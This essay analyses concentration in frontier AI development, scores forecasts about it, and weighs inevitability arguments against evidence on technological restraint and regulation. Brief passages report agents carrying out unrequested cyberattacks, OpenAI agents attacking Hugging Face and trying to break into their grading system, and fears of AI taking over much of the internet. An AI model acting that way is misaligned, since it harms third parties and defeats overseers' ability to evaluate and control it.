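The largest supplier changed within two years, so any lock-in was weak. But the three developers' combined share grew by 19 percentage points, mostly at the expense of smaller firms. Menlo also estimated that open-weight models' share of companies' use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Such estimates may undercount companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

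Revenue shares can change quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue, and one grew 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, the faster one would have about three-quarters of their combined revenue after 12 months. Anthropic did not keep up that pace. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's securities filing, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 47% higher than in the second, a rate that would multiply revenue by about 4.7 over a year.

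### Scoring the forecasts

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer entitled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". He wrote that volunteers working on open models were solving in weeks, for very little money, problems that Google still struggled with. He expected the volunteers to win, because people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. The memo gave no date for its two forecasts, one about the leaders' advantage and one about who would win the market, and they are best scored separately.

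In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The project would not have to involve outright nationalisation, as the government might work with developers through contracts, as it does with makers of military aircraft. If the deadline is the end of 2028, the 30% margin runs from about August 2027 to the spring of 2030.

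The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, China's government brings together its leading AI researchers in mid-2026. Nearly half of the country's AI computing power serves a group led by one company, and over 80% of new chips go to a single site. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president uses emergency economic powers in late 2027 to move most of the trailing developers' computing power to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The group wrote the scenario as a story to make its expectations concrete, so the individual events are less firm predictions than ordinary forecasts.

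Grogan reports that in April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the figure was heading for $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek: the most capable models tend towards monopoly | None; scored for 2026 | Three developers had models of similar capability | Failed |
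| Google memo: neither Google nor OpenAI has a lasting advantage | None; scored for 2026 | OpenAI lost its clear lead, but both were still among the top three | Held in part |
| Google memo: open models win the market | None; scored for 2026 | Companies mostly paid for closed ones | Failed |
| Amodei: a frontier training run costs $5 billion to $10 billion | 2026 | Most 2026 Claude models probably cost under $140 million to train | Failing so far |
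| *AI 2027*: China pools nearly half its AI computing | Mid-2026 | Several Chinese companies still developed separate models | Failed |
| *AI 2027*: the US moves rivals' computing to one developer | Late 2027 | No such transfer | Not due |
| Aschenbrenner: a US government AGI project | 2028 | Voluntary commitments, but no joint project | Not due |

The score for Vipra and Korinek is harsh, since they described a tendency and set no date. Their forecast of strong competition behind the frontier looks right so far. Their forecast about the frontier itself also held if it meant that only a few companies would supply the best models.

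Under the usual margin, Amodei's forecast has until about the autumn of 2027 to come true. Anthropic has not disclosed the cost of its largest models. If any developer spent more than $5 billion on a single training run, Amodei would arguably be right.

The score for China is based on the companies' public behaviour. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others were still releasing competing models in 2026, and American agencies named six separate companies in their complaint about distillation. A secret programme is possible, but one that used half the country's AI computing would be hard to hide.

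Aschenbrenner's forecast will be the hardest to score because "some form" could cover many arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump and several companies signed voluntary commitments. Reuters reports that under these, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This would put separate companies under supervision rather than combine them in a shared project. The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of Claude, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September. A government that wanted to combine the leading developers would be unlikely to start by excluding one of them, though it might quickly reverse that decision if it came to think a rival country was ahead.

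## Inevitability claims in AI safety strategy

If only a few companies lead AI development, governments could try to slow it, supervise it or merge the companies' projects. Many people in the industry reply that such efforts are pointless because the outcome is already fixed. They often treat evidence that someone will build advanced AI as evidence on the separate questions of how fast it will arrive, who will control it and what governments can do about it.

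| Claim | What would count against it | What people could still choose if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build advanced AI | Every capable developer gives it up | When, by whom and with what safeguards |
| It will arrive at a given speed | Progress slows after a change of policy | Safeguards and ownership |
| A few actors will control it | Many developers match the leaders | Which actors, and under what rules |
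| No policy can alter any of this | One policy that alters any part of it | Nothing |

A forecast can be very confident without being an inevitability claim. Someone might give a technology a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and also think a treaty would cut the chance to 40%.

### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers entirely, and that hopes of building only AI that assists them are mistaken. They compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there.

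Barnett and colleagues begin their argument with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern, because enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed by about 2020 and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

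Cases of simultaneous invention are good evidence that no single inventor is essential. If five independent teams each have an even chance of inventing something within ten years, the chance that all five fail is only about 3%. But this calculation doesn't apply to policy, because a law or a shortage of chips could stop all five at once. Simultaneous invention also doesn't determine what happens afterwards. Somebody would have patented a telephone in the 1870s without Bell, but it took companies, courts and regulators until the 1920s to settle who would run the network.

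The essay's next premise is that isolated societies develop similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigated farms, currency and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism, smugglers took British industrial machinery abroad despite an export ban, and American controls on encryption collapsed in the 1990s. A list of failures can't show how often bans fail, because it leaves out bans that worked.

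The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which is about decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They say cloning looks like a real counterexample, but that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. They therefore limit their conclusion to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, and they expect attempts to prevent these to fail. They think AI is one of these technologies because a machine could in principle do any task.

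Both explanations are plausible, since it is easier to give something up when a substitute exists or the reward is far away. But the explanation for cloning keeps that case from counting against the thesis for a very long time. If nobody has cloned a person by 2100, Barnett and colleagues could still say that too little time had passed.

### Whether the thesis can fail

The best-known reply came from Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users. In *Technocalvinism*, he named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He argues that the view can't be falsified, because a believer can say a technology's advantage was decisive if people adopt it quickly and wasn't decisive if they decline it. He also notes that Barnett and colleagues start with a claim about technologies in general and later narrow it to those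 with a decisive advantage.

Drago is right about the essay as written, which gives no measure of advantage and no deadline. But a researcher could make the thesis testable by defining a decisive advantage beforehand, perhaps as one that lets a country defeat an equal opponent or a company halve its costs within ten years. The researcher would then list every technology that seemed to meet the definition when people first proposed restricting it, and count how many restrictions lasted. Nobody appears to have done this.

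Drago's historical examples are stronger evidence against the premise that societies converge. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't build carts, although their porters could have pushed them. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to wagons. In the second century BC the Greeks built a geared machine that predicted the positions of the planets, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Societies with similar knowledge didn't always develop the same technologies in the same order.

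The Aztecs' lack of carts is less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain AI, because none of their rivals had carts either, so they didn't face the competition that Dafoe thinks drives adoption. AI developers, by contrast, follow each other's releases closely and would notice a rival's advantage within weeks.

Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power before they could compete with coal, and mass production then made them cheap. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already accept that people have choices about energy. Drago answers, fairly, that good substitutes for fossil fuels didn't exist until people decided to pay for them. He overstates the result, though, when he says renewables generate close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share in 2025 was about a third.

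He wants people to steer AI in the same way, towards personal models that serve one user, cheap models that run on local machines, and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits this is speculative. He based part of his case on how poor the autonomous agents of 2025 were, and that part has dated quickly. By the summer of 2026, groups of agents were carrying out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

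Drago also thinks his opponents' conduct contradicts their theory, because people who believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This objection is weaker, since Barnett and colleagues say people can choose whether to hasten automation, and hiring engineers is consistent with that. They also allow that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is all that many AI safety proposals involve. Even if every premise in the essay were sound, it would support only the claim that someone will build AI that replaces workers. It wouldn't follow that nobody can control how fast that AI is built or what safeguards it has.

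### The evidence on restraint

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had them. Four nations had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

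The nuclear record supports the claim that someone will build a powerful weapon once it is possible. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and the largest powers have not disarmed under any treaty. But dozens of countries that could have built a bomb did not. Some had the protection of a nuclear ally, and others decided that a bomb would cost too much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, which work partly because enriching uranium requires large, specialised plants that are hard to hide. If a decisive military advantage made restraint impossible, the number of nuclear states should be much closer to the 15 to 25 that Kennedy warned of in 1963.

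Kennedy's warning was conditional, not a claim of inevitability. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and in the same press conference he said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful". The low number today therefore doesn't prove him wrong, and his warning may have helped keep it low.

The encryption controls are a better example of failure, though they lasted longer than the essay implies. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies could not freely export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held spare keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and the government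 had abandoned the plan by 1996.

The US government did not lift most of its limits on encryption exports until January 2000. Until the late 1990s, American companies generally had to sell foreigners software with keys only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 workstations broke one in eight days by trying possible keys. The controls therefore weakened security abroad for years before they failed. They failed because anybody could copy a program or write a new one.

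Model weights and published training methods are as easy to copy as software, so attempts to ban them would probably fail, as the encryption controls did. Advanced chips are more like enriched uranium, because they come from a handful of factories and are much easier to control. That comparison is weaker if developers can reach the frontier with fewer chips, as Kaplan's figures suggest.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected other cases of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to answer people who dismissed slowing AI as impossible without looking at the record. Her list includes human cloning, geoengineering, genetic changes to human embryos, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. American regulators stopped trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, after children in an early trial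 developed rheumatic fever.

These cases show that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped for decades. But few of them offered one country or company a quick victory over its rivals, so they don't refute the narrower version of Mechanize's thesis. The medical cases also involved companies that already needed a regulator's permission, which AI developers mostly don't need.

The history of genetic engineering is a closer precedent for what many AI safety researchers want. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. The pause lasted less than a year. The biologists never intended to stop genetic engineering, which went on to become an industry, but they changed its timing and its safeguards.

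### "If we do not build it, others will"

AI companies have used a version of the inevitability argument to explain their own existence. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, calls its strategy a calculated bet and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 26 January, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that authoritarian governments would carry on even if every company in the democratic countries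 held back. He saw no way to persuade those governments to stop.

How much this argument proves depends on who is holding back.

| Who stops | Who carries on | Rough delay before someone reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Two close rivals | Under a month |
| All three leading companies | Other American firms and Chinese developers | 3 to 12 months |
| All companies in democratic countries | Mainly Chinese developers, with fewer chips | A few years at most |

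The first figure divides the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models by Anthropic's rate of improvement. The second uses the estimated lag of open-weight models. The third is Amodei's guess at how long chip controls could hold back authoritarian countries. The second and third may be too short, because some followers train on the leaders' outputs and would have less to copy if the leaders stopped.

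The argument is therefore strong when a single company uses it and weaker when a group of companies does. It can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that slows down alone gains nothing. The result depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down:

- If it gains 5, racing pays better whatever the rival does. Both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Only an enforceable rule can change that.
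- If it gains 3, each company prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing pays once p exceeds two-thirds.

In the second case, each company could honestly say that its rival would build the technology anyway, but this would be true only because both believed it. Outside checks could raise their trust in each other above the two-thirds they need.

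Amodei proposed such checks eight months after calling a slowdown untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

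Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

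ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed that development should slow. Amodei thought the most achievable international step was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with its deterrent.

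In January Amodei described the speed of AI development as nearly fixed, although his own company helps to set it. In September several of the people he had expected to press on said that they wanted to slow down. Amodei could argue that he has been consistent, because his January essay allowed for slight moderation behind chip controls and "pacing" does not mean halting. He also explained that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. ABC News lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down, and no measurement yet shows that development has slowed. The episode is therefore evidence that rivals can agree in principle, but not that they will act on the agreement.

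### Whether one state-led project is unavoidable

Some strategists expect governments to end the rivalry between AI companies by taking over AGI development. Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no government would leave such a powerful military technology to start-ups, and that private firms could not protect it from foreign spies. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

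Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would be bad. A single project would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. It would have fewer sites to defend from spies, but each would be a more tempting target. The deciding argument is that companies and governments can check one another's power when there are several projects, whereas whoever ran a single project might have no equal.

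Davidson and Hadshar also reject the idea that centralisation is inevitable. They recommend improving both possible outcomes, a single project or several, rather than making a single project more likely. Events since then support them, as the Trump administration negotiated with separate companies in 2026. A government can get secure laboratories and early access to the best models through contracts and regulation, without merging companies. A war or a serious attack could quickly lead to centralisation, but only through a political decision. If officials came to believe that a single project was unavoidable, they would be more likely to create one.

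### Policies that need concentration

Many proposals for governing AI assume that only a few organisations can build the most capable models. If that is true, a government can supervise the whole frontier by watching those organisations, but the same rules will cover a shrinking share of the risk if others become able to build such models.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It mentions possible future laws but creates none, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back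 data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that auditors will check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies promised to stop their systems from hacking others.

The accord covers the three leading developers, two of the companies trying to catch them and the main supplier of their chips. For now, that is most of the frontier. But it binds no Chinese developer, and a newcomer that matched the leaders would have no obligations until it signed. If followers reach today's capabilities in 3 to 12 months, the accord gives everyone else about that long to prepare for each new danger. That time could be valuable, for example to fix software flaws before attackers can find them with cheaper models.

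Rules based on compute thresholds, which cover any model trained with more than a set number of operations, depend even more on concentration. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wanted outsiders to test models above a compute threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

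A fixed threshold loses its grip as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026, which is the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the requirement falls quickly:

| Year | Operations needed | Rough cost of renting the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
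| 2028 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |

By 2027 a developer could reach the capability with a sixth of the computing that triggers the rule. The government could lower the threshold each year, but it would then have to supervise many more developers, most of them harmless. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below 10²⁶. Some laws also cover companies based on their revenue, which catches large developers whatever their training methods but misses small ones.

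Someone who believes that AI will inevitably concentrate has more reason to expect regulation to work, because there would be fewer companies to supervise. Those who expect dispersal have more reason to doubt regulation, and should put more weight on defences that don't depend on controlling developers, such as secure software and vaccines. Concentration also carries the danger that worried Davidson and Hadshar.

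### When steering is worth the cost

Uncertainty about inevitability doesn't prevent a decision. Suppose an attempt to steer AI costs 5 units, gains 100 if it succeeds, and can succeed only if the outcome is not already fixed. If p is the probability that the outcome is fixed, and steering always works when it isn't, the attempt pays when:

(1 − p) × 100 > 5

That is true for any p below 95%. At 90% the expected gain is 10, twice the cost. Someone who thinks the outcome is probably fixed should still make the attempt unless they are nearly certain.

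The assumption that steering always works is generous. If it succeeds with probability s when the outcome is open, the condition becomes (1 − p) × s × 100 > 5, and the limit on p falls:

| Chance that steering works if the outcome is open | Steering pays if the chance of inevitability is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | Never |

Steering can also backfire. Suppose a careful company slows down, the outcome turns out to be fixed, and a careless rival takes the lead, causing a further loss of 20. The attempt is then worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 100 − 20p > 5, so p must be below about 79%. Slowing AI would also harm many patients by delaying medical research. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If the loss from slowing AI were 40 instead of 5, the original limit on p would drop from 95% to 60%.

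These numbers are invented, but they move the argument to questions people can investigate, such as whether a particular policy would work and whom it would help if it failed. They also show how certain a fatalist must be. Of the 20 earlier forecasts that centralisation would happen or bring benefits, 35% held at least in part. A forecast that failed can't have described an inevitable outcome, so at most 35% of them did. The record is a poor guide to whether someone will build advanced AI, since those forecasts were mostly about who would run a technology that already existed. But it doesn't support 95% certainty in claims about control.

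### Flat claims and conditional forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will come to prefer AI researchers to its best human ones, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic influenced these extrapolations most.

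Lifland and colleagues then urge the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, because they think companies are not ready to control such a system. The forecast is compatible with this advice because the condition leaves open how much a slowdown would change the date. Someone who believed in inevitability could not consistently hold both.

An ideal conditional forecast would give a probability for each case. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 at 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 20%. The overall chance is then 60% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). Publishing only that figure would hide the 50-point difference between the two cases, which is the part that matters to a government. An inevitability claim implies that this difference is zero.

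Attaching conditions to a forecast can also make it harder to prove wrong. If automated researchers fail to arrive in 2027 and companies have adopted a few mild limits, Lifland and colleagues could say a slowdown had occurred. Their forecast would be easier to score if they said in advance how large a "substantial" slowdown must be, perhaps by setting a minimum delay between training runs or a minimum cut in spending on them.

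Lifland and Kokotajlo's record suggests that they would accept a bad score. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. The chance of so large a speed-up by then was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. With the usual 30% margin, their forecast for 2027 would still count as correct if it came true by the spring of 2028.
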